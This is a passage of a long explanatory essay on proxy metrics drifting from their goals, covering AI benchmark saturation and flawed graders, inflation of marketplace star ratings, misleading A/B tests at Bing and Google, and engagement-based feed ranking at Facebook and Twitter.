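Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The share with high or very high saturation was 42.9% among those less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old, but this trend was not statistically significant. Age and the number of questions were still the most consistent predictors of saturation in a regression that included several properties. The researchers think developers gradually optimise for a fixed test, which narrows the differences between models, but acknowledge that their data cannot establish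 the cause. The sample may understate the effect of age because it excludes benchmarks without up-to-date leaderboards, and people may have stopped updating some of those leaderboards because the benchmarks were saturated.

Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, partly because a larger n makes the standard error in the formula smaller. If the benchmark with scores of 92% and 90% had 4,000 questions instead of 1,000, S would fall from 0.93 to 0.86 without any change in the models. Larger tests do measure small differences more precisely, so the advice to build them is sound, but the association is not independent evidence for that advice.

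Several other properties turned out to matter less than people often assume:

- **Popularity.** Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the association was not significant once the researchers accounted for age (p = 0.12). Nor was there a significant link with how often developers reported a benchmark.
- **Answer format.** Open-ended questions did not measurably delay saturation compared with multiple choice or other closed formats.
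- **Templates.** Benchmarks built from repeated question patterns did not differ significantly from the rest (p = 0.10).
- **Language.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.

Benchmarks with known quality problems, such as wrong answers or contamination, were more saturated than the others, but they were also about 20 months older. Flaws may have helped models reach similar scores, or people may have had more time to find flaws in older tests. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, and some, such as ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard, remained unsaturated despite years of use. These groups also differed in age, so the advantage is only tentative.

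Most surprisingly, Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, even though developers cannot see the questions in private test sets, which should reduce contamination. In their conference slides, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list the protective effect of private tests among the myths that the study debunked.

That conclusion is too strong, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If keeping questions secret halved the chance of high saturation, from 48% to 24%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be highly saturated about a quarter of the time. A sample this small could therefore easily miss a large benefit. Secrecy also might not prevent saturation, because it makes cheating harder but does not stop models from learning to do the task.

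### Solved or stuck

Saturation can be good news, as it was for the help desk when nearly every customer was satisfied. Akhtar and colleagues consider it a problem only when scores bunch together even though the models have not mastered the task, for example because the test is too small or narrow to reveal the remaining differences.

Akhtar and Reuel also distinguish saturation from *stagnation*, in which nobody can reliably tell the top scores apart but those scores are not near the ceiling. A stagnant benchmark can become useful again when someone develops a better kind of model. They give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example. A saturated benchmark usually needs harder questions or a replacement.

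The index does not distinguish saturation from stagnation. Because the true ceiling is usually unknown, Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score instead, so the best model is at the "ceiling" by definition. LiveBench has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%, and the researchers describe it as stagnant. Some of the 29 highly saturated benchmarks may therefore be stagnant under the researchers' own definition.

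To tell saturation from stagnation, someone has to examine the questions that the best models get wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports an expert audit of 152 cases from three benchmarks drawn from public sources. The experts attributed 148 to the benchmark or its automatic grader and only four to the model. After the researchers removed flawed questions and corrected the grading, average scores rose by 46 points, to between 84.8% and 94.6%. The original scores had made the models seem far from mastering the material.

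The same researchers audited expert-written physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Before the corrections, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 47.3% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 47.0%, which looked like stagnation. Afterwards they scored 78.7% and 75.7%. The errors had lowered both scores by about 30 points and may have hidden a real difference between the models. The corrected scores cover only the questions the auditors kept, so they depend on the auditors' judgement of which were faulty. Faulty tests also lowered the highest achievable score on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark.

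### When nearly everyone has five stars

Online marketplaces have a similar problem with star ratings. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) examines a large online labour market where employers hire freelancers for remote work such as programming and data entry. After each contract, the employer can write a review and rate the freelancer from one to five stars on several qualities, including skill and communication. Neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed, so employers need not fear a bad rating in return.

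The average rating rose from 3.74 stars at the beginning of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. In the same data, the share of contracts with a perfect rating rose from 33% to 85%. Average ratings also rose in four other marketplaces, including one for home rentals and one for local services.

Freelancers might have improved, or the platform might have become better at matching them with employers. Filippas and colleagues call the alternative *reputation inflation*, meaning that raters give higher scores without being more satisfied. They could not observe satisfaction directly, so they compared the public ratings with two other measures.

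The platform began asking employers for an additional, private rating, which it said it would not show to freelancers or other employers. From June 2014, it asked how likely they were to recommend the freelancer, on a scale from 0 to 10. Over the next nine months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly. This is strong evidence against growing satisfaction, at least in that period, because the same people were judging the same work. An earlier version of the private question asked whether the employer would hire the freelancer again. Of the employers who answered "definitely not", 28.4% had publicly given more than four stars. Employers who were privately satisfied almost never gave a bad public rating.

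The other measure was the text of the reviews, which covered the whole period. The researchers trained a model on early reviews to predict the star rating from the text, then applied it to later reviews. Public ratings rose by 0.90 stars to 4.86, but the text of the latest reviews implied an average of 4.25. On this estimate, inflation accounts for 67.7% of the increase. With a model trained on a later set of reviews, the estimate was 56.6%.

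Filippas and colleagues consider these estimates conservative because praise in written reviews may have become inflated too. But an imperfect text model could make the estimates too high, because its predictions tend to stay close to the average of its training data and may miss part of a real improvement. A simpler comparison that avoids some of this difficulty found that reviews containing the word "terrible" averaged 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. It is uncertain exactly how much of the rise in ratings was due to inflation, but employers had clearly become more generous with their stars.

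Filippas and colleagues propose that ratings inflate because a bad rating hurts the freelancer, and some of that harm comes back to the employer as guilt or an angry complaint. In their model, an employer who has received poor work gives an honest rating only if the benefit of honesty, b, exceeds c · Δw, where Δw is the income the freelancer will lose because of the bad rating and c is the fraction of that loss the employer feels. They argue that inflation then causes more inflation. When nearly everyone has five stars, four stars become a warning, so employers have to give higher ratings to avoid harming freelancers.

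The basic version of the model does not produce this feedback. As more employers inflate their ratings, a good rating reveals less about quality, and freelancers lose less income from a bad one. Filippas and colleagues find that inflation makes a bad rating more damaging only in an extension where employers always report the very worst work, because a bad rating then increasingly identifies terrible freelancers.

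In March 2015, the platform announced that it would show each freelancer's average private rating on their profile, updating it only after five new ratings so that freelancers could not tell who had given which score. The private ratings began to rise immediately, while the scores predicted from the written reviews barely changed. In the simplest estimate, the gap between the two widened by 0.13 points on the ten-point scale. The effect is small, and there was no comparison group whose ratings stayed private. Still, it is what Goodhart's law would predict, since employers became less candid once the ratings had consequences. Guilt is a more likely explanation than fear of retaliation, because freelancers could not identify the raters.

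Inflation does more damage when the scale has a maximum. If every employer adds half a star on a five-star scale, work that would once have earned four and a half stars receives the same rating as work that deserved five, and no statistical correction can recover the difference from the stars alone. Without a maximum, the order of the freelancers would stay the same, and the platform could subtract the extra half star.

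Filippas and colleagues estimated this loss of information by measuring how much of the variation in each quarter's ratings the freelancer's identity explained. The unexplained share, which they treat as noise, rose from 0.32 in 2007 to 0.70 in 2016. Their calculation assumes that the true differences between freelancers stayed the same size. If the weakest freelancers left the platform, ratings would also have become less informative because those who remained were more alike, as happens with a benchmark that models have mastered.

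Ratings can also inflate far below the ceiling. Janssen and Ribar (2025), in *Expertise, accuracy, and reputation inflation in the wine market*, analysed about 5.45 million English-language reviews from the wine platform Vivino. The average rating rose from 3.67 stars in 2014 to 3.86 in 2020, while the rating predicted from the text stayed almost flat, at about 3.8. The increase was much smaller than on the labour market, which fits Filippas and colleagues' expectation that ratings of products would inflate less than ratings of people. It is also harder to explain by guilt about hurting someone, because the reviewers were rating wines. Ratings from experienced reviewers, identified mainly by their number of followers, rose by 0.20 stars, compared with 0.15 for everyone else, although Janssen and Ribar had expected experienced reviewers to keep steadier standards.

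## Product experiments in which the metric rises and the product gets worse

Unlike the employers who inflated star ratings, the users of a product may know nothing about the metric. The metric can still diverge from its goal because the company uses it to decide which changes to keep. Large online companies make thousands of these decisions a year, mostly by running A/B tests.

### How an A/B test turns a metric into a target

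Before an A/B test, a team must choose an *overall evaluation criterion*, the metric or weighted set of metrics that decides which version wins. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, the opening chapter of a textbook on A/B testing, the team must be able to measure the criterion within a week or two and believe that raising it advances the company's long-term goals. Profit fails the second condition, because a company can increase it for a while by raising prices and then lose its customers.

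At Microsoft's Bing search engine, the several hundred people on the relevance team must improve a single metric by 2% every year. Bing measures their progress by adding up the effects of all the changes they release. The team tests thousands of variants, so some look good by luck. Bing therefore tests each successful change again and counts only the second result. This removes the bias from picking lucky winners, but a change that raises the metric without helping users will pass the second test as easily as the first.

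According to the same chapter, typical improvements in key metrics are small, between 0.1% and 2%. Bing's advertising team increased revenue by 15–25% a year mainly by releasing monthly packages of such improvements. After several hundred small decisions, the product has moved a long way in whichever direction raises the metric, even if nobody decided to rebuild the product around it.

### The Bing bug

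*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a Bing experiment in which a bug gave users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user by more than 30%. By comparison, the most lucrative idea in Bing's history, a longer headline for ads, raised revenue by 12%.

When a bug made Bing's search results worse, people who didn't find what they wanted searched again, which added queries. People also clicked on ads more often, because the ads looked more relevant beside bad results. Bing's executives had made query share and revenue per search two of their main long-term goals, and teams on many projects had incentives to raise them. The bug greatly improved the short-term versions of both measures.

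Query share is the number of distinct queries on Bing in a month divided by the number on all search engines. An immediate repeat of the same query within half an hour doesn't count. Bing can easily measure its own queries, and Kohavi and colleagues split them into three factors:

Distinct queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The three factors behave very differently in an A/B test:

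- **Users per month** should rise if the product improves, but a test cannot show this because its design fixes the size of each group. If the sizes differ much from the plan, there is probably a bug.
- **Queries per session** should usually fall, since a good search engine answers the question quickly. But someone who finds the answer at the first attempt and someone who gives up after the first attempt both make one query. A lower number is good only if people still complete their tasks, which is hard to measure.
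- **Sessions per user** should rise, because satisfied people come back more often. Bing made this a key component of its overall evaluation criterion.

A made-up example shows how the total number of queries can mislead. Suppose 1,000 people each have ten sessions a month and make two queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. Bing's results then get worse, so people need 2.4 queries per session and come back 5% less often. The total rises 14%, to 22,800. Sessions would have to fall by almost 17% before the total dropped below 20,000.

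Kohavi and colleagues do not report what the bug did to sessions per user, but other evidence supports their reasoning. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment in which Bing deliberately made its results less relevant. Users put more effort into rephrasing their queries, then gradually lost confidence and returned less often. The 2012 paper also describes a bug, possibly a different one, that gave people a very bad experience, and their behaviour had not fully recovered three months later.

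Sessions per user is also only a proxy. Someone who gives up on a search and tries again an hour later adds a session. Kohavi and colleagues would have preferred to count tasks per user but had no good way of identifying them.

Bing kept pursuing revenue but required that gains leave user engagement intact. This makes engagement a *guardrail metric*, one that must not get worse while a team raises another. Kohavi's *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing* (2013) gives the example of adding links to ads. The links increased revenue but worsened the user metrics, probably because they took up more of the page. Bing then reduced the average number of ads per query. The combined change still earned tens of millions of dollars a year, with a neutral effect on users.

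### Users who learn to ignore ads

In a search for the best number of ads, some of the damage may appear only after the test has ended. People who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, an effect called *ad blindness*. Good ads have the opposite effect, *ad sightedness*. Google's researchers split revenue into factors much as Bing had split queries, in an equation that *Banner Ads Considered Harmful*, an essay by the blogger Gwern, quotes:

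Revenue = users × tasks per user × queries per task × ads per query × clicks per ad × cost per click

Adding ads raises the fourth factor immediately. If the new ads are poor, people become less willing to click, which lowers the fifth factor over the following months. A two-week test captures the immediate gain but little of the later loss.

Simply running the test for longer does not solve the problem, as Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang explain in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015). The difference between the two groups combines the immediate effect of the ads with the effect of what users have learned. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it shifts with the season and with other changes to the system. Even a small shift can hide the learned effect, and the researchers found it practically impossible to correct for these shifts statistically.

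They solved this by showing both groups the same ads for a while after the test. Any remaining difference in clicks then had to come from the groups' earlier experience.

This method gives no answer until the test is over, which can take months. The researchers therefore added a way to follow the learning as it happened. Each day, they drew a new random group from a large pool of people who normally saw the old ads and showed them the new ones for that day only. They compared this group with people who had seen the new ads since the start. Both groups saw the same ads that day, but only one was used to them. (Google actually tracked browser cookies, which are an imperfect substitute for people.)

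Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number or ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve. The speed of this learning was similar across the changes. If half of it took six weeks, only about a fifth would have happened by the end of a two-week test.

The direction of learning depended on the quality of the ads people had seen or clicked. *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), the full paper on the research, measures quality by an ad's relevance and by the page it leads to. The researchers used such short-term measures in a model to predict the long-term effect, and built the predictions into a new overall evaluation criterion. They had very few data points because each required a study of about three months. They also warned that standard checks could overstate the model's accuracy, because several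 studies tested similar changes. The model did not cover changes to the page's visual design, whose effects were harder to predict.

As a result, Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to give more weight to users' satisfaction after they clicked, and it cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. It introduced one of these cuts over ten weeks, adding a tenth of its traffic each week, while some users kept the old version for comparison. The click rate per ad rose immediately and then kept climbing. It had risen more in groups that received the change earlier, as expected if users were learning.

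The evidence that users learned is strong, but the evidence about revenue is weaker. Google estimated that showing fewer ads would increase revenue in the long run, but did not publish the figures behind that estimate. Gwern notes that clicks per ad rose by at most 20% in the published chart, but would have to double to make up for halving the number of ads if nothing else changed. He concludes that people must have searched much more, but Google had found no statistically significant learned effect on the number of users or on tasks per user. The chart also covers only one of several reductions in ads, and advertisers competing for fewer places may have paid more per click.

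The delay also varies between products. The music service Pandora varied the number of ads for 21 months in an experiment with 34 million listeners. By the end, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening time by about 2%, mostly because people listened on fewer days or left altogether. Sigerson and colleagues report that effects after a year could be more than twice those after two months. Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) studied a professional network in *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*. According to Gwern's summary, most of the effect in their three-month experiment appeared early, but the experiment may have been too short to show the rest.

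### From one ad to six

Rashid and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found almost the same pattern as the Bing bug in a deliberate experiment, reported in *Adaptive Ad Load Design for Sponsored Search Markets*. They worked with a large Android app store in Asia that normally showed one ad above its search results. For 66 days, they assigned more than five million users to see between one and six ads per search.

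Showing six ads instead of one raised revenue per user by 43%. Searches per user also rose by up to 3%, probably because people had to look harder for the right app. App installs fell by up to 5% and daily engagement by up to 2.2%. A company that judged the test by searches and revenue would have chosen six ads despite the fall in installs.

A 5% loss of installs is large for this store. People install about 2.5 million apps a day from its search pages, only about 50,000 of them from ads. If the loss applied to everyone, it would be about 125,000 installs a day, two and a half times the number that ads originally produced. Engagement also trended downwards among people who saw at least four ads, so the full loss may not have appeared within 66 days. It is still unknown whether six ads would eventually cost the store money.

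The averages hid the fact that, for searches where ads rarely led to installs, additional ads reduced total installs and brought in no more revenue. Rashid and Yoganarasimhan built an algorithm that chooses the number of ads for each query from recent revenue and installs. In a 22-day trial, it earned about as much as always showing five ads and produced about 3% more installs. Because it relies on short-term results, it could miss a slow decline in how often people return. The store can check for this because a tenth of its users continue to see a fixed number of ads.

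### How often short tests mislead

Cases like these may make A/B tests seem to go wrong more often than they do. Sigerson and colleagues wrote their paper after a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that short-term gains rarely become long-term losses, and they suspected that reversals are overrepresented in published work because they are interesting. An analysis of 200 tests at Netflix found that two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months of data in 95% of cases. Kohavi and colleagues could not find any Microsoft experiment in which a significant effect reversed because users got used to a change.

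The exceptions tended to involve content quality, aggressive attempts to make money from games, and prices. Several of the documented cases come from social feeds, where low-quality posts can attract a lot of clicks. The reassuring results are also limited because two months is short compared with Pandora's experiment, and few companies run tests long enough to discover a reversal.

These comparisons also mostly follow the same metric over time. The Bing bug was a different kind of failure, because queries and revenue rose while the quality of the search results fell. If a company is watching the wrong metric, agreement between its two-week and two-month results does not show that the product improved.

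### Sensitive metrics and trustworthy ones

Bing could reduce that risk by judging every change on sessions per user, but hardly anything moves this metric. In *Seven Rules of Thumb for Web Site Experimenters*, Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2014) describe the effects in Bing's experiments as roughly normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.25%. According to their slides, this is based on thousands of experiments. About 95% of the effects would then lie between −0.5% and +0.5%. An increase of 2% would be eight standard deviations from the mean, so the team would look for a bug before accepting the result.

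Detecting such small effects takes a very large number of users. If the standard deviation of sessions per user is as large as the mean, a test would need about 2.5 million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.25% change at the usual significance level. With the same relative variation, 1,600 users per group would be enough to detect a 10% rise in queries. Kohavi and colleagues say that even Bing lacks the traffic to measure sessions per user as precisely as they would like.

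A longer test does not help much either. For most metrics, the uncertainty shrinks as more people visit the site during the test. But with sessions per user, the variation between people grows faster than the average, which cancels out the benefit of a larger sample. In Bing's data, the uncertainty in the percentage change stayed almost constant over 31 days. To reduce it, the company has to put more users into the test each day, which leaves fewer for other experiments.

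Positive results are also less trustworthy when real improvements are rare. Kohavi and colleagues calculate that if a third of ideas work, 89% of statistically significant results are real, assuming an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If only one idea in 500 works, as with Bing's biggest breakthroughs, the figure drops to 3%.

Teams can easily get clear results on a metric such as clicks on a new feature by making the feature bigger, but the additional clicks may come from elsewhere on the page. In one Bing experiment with more than five million users, moving a block of related searches to the bottom of the page cut its click rate by 17%, but the share of people who left without clicking on anything did not change measurably. In another case, Microsoft's MSN site seemed to be sending far more searches to Bing because the new code was running two searches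 whenever someone chose a suggested query.

Choosing a metric involves a trade-off between *sensitivity*, how readily it detects a change, and *directionality*, how reliably it moves the right way when the product improves. *The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) measures sensitivity in a company's archive of past experiments. For the company's main metric, profit during the test and the following four weeks, real effects accounted for only 10.4% of the variation in measured effects between experiments, and chance accounted for the rest. Among 69 alternative metrics, the median share due to real effects was 75.9%.

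This share also determines how much of a winning score is real when true values and errors follow normal distributions. If a change appears to raise profit by 1%, the best estimate of its real effect is about 0.1%, assuming the average change has no effect.

A sensitive proxy can therefore be a better guide to profit than measured profit. The correlation between measured and real profit effects is √0.104, or about 0.32. For a proxy with the median share, the correlation between its measured effect and the real profit effect is r × √0.759, or about 0.87r, where r is the correlation between the real effects on the two metrics. Choosing changes by the proxy is better for profit on average if r is above about 0.37, a modest requirement. But if r is negative, measuring the proxy more precisely makes the company choose harmful changes more consistently.

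A company can also combine a proxy metric with its main metric. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) shows that the best weights depend on the size of the experiment. In an infinitely large test, all the weight should go to the main metric, because chance no longer obscures it. Smaller tests should rely partly on the proxy. The company should run many small experiments if the proxy is excellent, and fewer, larger ones if it is poor. To make these choices, it must estimate the proxy's quality from past experiments or other evidence.

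Even with a well-chosen main metric, a company can miss harm that builds up gradually. If it releases 100 changes that each reduce sessions per user by 0.05%, people will end up visiting about 5% less often. Under the earlier assumption about variation, a test would need more than 60 million users in each group to detect one of these changes reliably. The combined drop is much easier to detect if the company keeps a *holdout*, a group of users who stay on the old version for a long time, and compares them with everyone else.

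## Optimising for user reactions: social feeds and chatbots

Larger tests and holdouts measure a metric more precisely, but they don't help much if the metric records the wrong thing. Social networks and chatbot companies run this risk because they learn mostly from users' reactions, such as clicks, comments and shares on a social network or thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on a chatbot. Reactions are plentiful and easy to collect, whereas asking people what they thought of every post would be slow and annoy them.

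A reaction to a post or a chatbot's answer is good evidence that it caught someone's attention. It is weaker evidence that the person would choose more of the same after some thought, and weaker still that it did them any good. Researchers call choices inferred from behaviour *revealed preferences* and answers to direct questions *stated preferences*. In April 2023, for example, Twitter used revealed preferences to rank posts, predicting ten kinds of engagement that included replying to a post and lingering on it for at least two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes a theory that algorithms trained on quick, impulsive behaviour reproduce the biases of the thinking behind it.

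People may also be getting what they want. Later studies of YouTube found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, though researchers had once suspected the site's recommendations of leading them there. Finding out whether a feed has drifted from its goal requires asking users what they want to see or measuring how the feed affects them. Asking users is imperfect, because they may give the answer that sounds respectable.

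### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2017, Facebook's users began commenting, liking and resharing less, and they wrote fewer posts of their own. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article based on leaked internal documents, reports that staff feared people might eventually leave. In January 2018, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg announced that the News Feed, the site's main stream of posts, would favour interaction with friends and family over passive viewing. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but value that time more. The executive in charge of the feed said that Facebook had been giving slightly too much weight to time spent, so the change was partly an attempt to repair a flawed proxy metric.

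The replacement was a points system called *meaningful social interactions*, or MSI. Facebook arranged the feed to encourage interactions that earned many points:

| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text | 5 |
| Short comment, or reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

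A comment was "significant" if it contained roughly five or more different words or symbols. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on the relationship between the two people, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment started at 30 points, so an insult of that length from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, as many as nine likes with no reduction.

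*Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's article on the same leak, reports that staff built the first version in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also studied experiments in which some posts got extra likes or comments, and used the results to predict how many new posts people would write. Jenna Burrell, a researcher outside the company, noted that the document describing this work mentioned no questions about the content of posts or comments. The points recorded how much effort people put into responding, but not whether they were pleased or furious.

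By most of Facebook's own measures, the change succeeded. It slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using the site each day. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances. Hagey and Horwitz write that time spent on Facebook fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, whereas Metz describes an internal note that listed more time looking at the feed among the benefits. But when staff repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

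That autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the most divisive posts were doing best. One list of things that "almost all white people" were supposedly guilty of saying had received 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti wrote that staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". Political parties in several countries made similar complaints. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had shifted its posts from half negative to 80% negative.

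BuzzFeed and the parties had an interest in protecting their own reach, and the Polish figure is one team's estimate about its own work, but Facebook's data was consistent with their accounts. In November 2018, an employee found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, then found the same pattern for 13 other publishers and sites. Other researchers at the company found that misinformation and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. A 2019 report that Nieman Lab (2021) summarises found that the change had pushed up articles on topics such as abortion and guns.

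Before launch, Facebook had tested the new scale three times on a subset of its users. Such a test can measure how people respond to existing posts, but publishers have little reason to change what they write for a small share of their audience. Once the ranking applies to almost everyone, a comparison group doesn't reveal whether publishers have started writing angrier posts either, because its members see posts by the same publishers.

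### Changing the weights

Facebook's employees argued for years about the "angry" reaction. Zuckerberg had once encouraged a user to click it to show dislike, although this made Facebook show similar posts more often. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more frequent on misinformation and toxic political posts. A proposal to reduce their weight worldwide failed at the last minute that year. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021) reports that Facebook cut the value of reactions from five likes to four in 2018 and to one and a half in 2020. In September 2020, Facebook set the value of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

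Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. Some of the improvement may have come from other changes made around the same time. For example, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which people had been using to push posts up the feed at 15 points each. Angry reactions were also rare compared with likes, which helps explain why activity did not fall. People clicked "angry" about 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, angry reactions would have produced only about 3% as many points as likes. They could still matter a great deal to the posts that attracted them.

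Facebook tried to limit some harmful posts by halving their ranking scores. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few reached a billion, while an average post scored a few hundred. A post with a score of a billion would stay at the top of the feed even after its score was halved.

Another proposed repair was to stop giving posts extra credit in the ranking for the comments and shares that Facebook predicted they would collect as they were reshared. This reduced the spread of false content in early tests, and Facebook made the change for political and health posts in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed going further, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea. But she told colleagues that "we wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook was therefore judging a change to the metric by its effect on that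 same metric, which favoured leaving it as it was. In August 2021, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests of a feed that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

Facebook disputes the overall account. Its spokesman Andy Stone said a ranking change could not have caused divisions that had been growing for decades. Another spokesperson said the new metric was not a "sea change", since Facebook had already used likes, comments and shares to rank posts. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (Clegg, 2021), the company's head of global affairs accused the newspaper of quoting selectively and denied that Facebook ignored inconvenient research. Clegg's examples concern vaccines and well-being, and he does not discuss the point weights.

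Stone's answer is fair, but he was responding to a broader claim than the one in the memos. Facebook's researchers mostly said that the feed rewarded angry posts, which could be true even if the feed had little effect on the country's politics.

### Comparing Twitter's feed with what users wanted

Leaked documents show only part of what a ranking does. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues made a more direct comparison on Twitter. They recruited 806 American users, mostly through a site for paid online work, and had each install a browser extension. The extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based feed would have shown. At the same moment, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts that the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

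The second list was *reverse-chronological* (newest first), so it reflected the participants' own choices about whom to follow. Any difference between the lists came from Twitter's ranking. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, with positive numbers meaning more in the engagement feed.

| Rating by the participant | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the tweet expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
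| Anger the participant felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether they wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 standard deviations) and made participants feel worse about that side (0.17). Participants also felt somewhat happier reading it, so it seems to have intensified emotions in general, with anger increasing the most.

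The bottom row of the table matters most for Goodhart's law. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with the engagement feed. Participants also said they slightly preferred that feed's tweets overall, but not its political tweets. A company that checked only whether users liked the feed overall would have missed this exception.

Milli and colleagues then tried ranking by stated preferences, selecting the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. This simulated feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The new ranking mainly removed attacks on the participant's own side, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. In a variation, the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing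 the less hostile one, which greatly reduced hostility without giving people more of their own side's views. A real platform would also have far more than 20 tweets to choose from, including polite ones from political opponents.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The ranking algorithm also had some influence on the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts it has shown them. This probably made the two feeds more alike, so the audit may have underestimated the ranking's effect.

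### Whether a feed changes political attitudes

A tweet can briefly make someone dislike their political opponents without changing their politics. Academics working with Meta looked for lasting changes during the 2020 US election and published the main results in 2023. In one experiment, they gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for up to three months. In others, they removed reshared posts or showed people less from politically like-minded sources. These changes altered what people saw, and the chronological feed also reduced their engagement. The researchers detected no effect on polarisation or other political attitudes.

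A later experiment on X gives a reason to be careful with that result. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 4,965 users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023. About three-quarters were already using the algorithmic feed. Switching it off had no significant effect on their political attitudes, similar to the result at Meta.

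Switching the algorithm on made people who had been using the chronological feed more engaged, and moved their opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, 25.2% of those who switched thought that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also more likely to follow conservative accounts. Gauthier and colleagues think switching the algorithm off has so little effect because people keep following the accounts it introduced to them.

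The Meta studies started with people who had used the algorithm for years, so they could not measure the effect of first exposure. The X experiment, however, found no effect in either direction on *affective polarisation*, the gap between how warmly people feel about their own party and the other one. The users who switched the algorithm on were also unusual because they had avoided X's default feed. The results may not apply to other users or to Facebook.

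These experiments all changed individual users' feeds and left the rest of the network alone. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out that this violates a standard assumption of randomised trials, that one person's outcome does not depend on the treatment others receive. If a ranking makes politicians post more attacks, people in both the treatment and control groups see them, as happened with Facebook's publishers.

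*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment with rankings that updated as people used them. Compared with a neutral ranking, one that rewarded engagement and personalised the results led to a more polarised audience and more consumption of ideologically extreme material. The experiment tested both features together, so it does not isolate the effect of rewarding engagement.

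Other researchers have used browser extensions to test feeds that the platforms don't offer. Piccardi and colleagues (2025) moved hostile political posts down the feed on X, and after ten days affective polarisation had fallen by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test on Facebook, X and Reddit during and after the 2024 US election. It assigned 9,386 people to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative raised compassionate or well-reasoned posts and lowered insults and outrage, and another added news from a politically balanced list of sources.

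On average, the alternatives reduced the party gap by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small effect, though it would reverse about two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. The researchers chose ten main outcomes in advance. If these were independent and the alternatives had no effect, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test. The result is more believable than that figure suggests because the estimates for all five alternatives pointed the same way and Piccardi and colleagues had found something similar. The experiment covered only desktop computers, so most participants probably saw plenty of unaltered posts on their phones.

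Daily time spent, the platforms' own metric, fell by 22 seconds per person on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but rose by 19 seconds on X. A feed designed for another purpose could not have increased time spent on X if X's own ranking had already maximised it. Together with Facebook's experience of removing the angry reaction, this suggests that companies can sometimes make a feed less divisive without reducing engagement.

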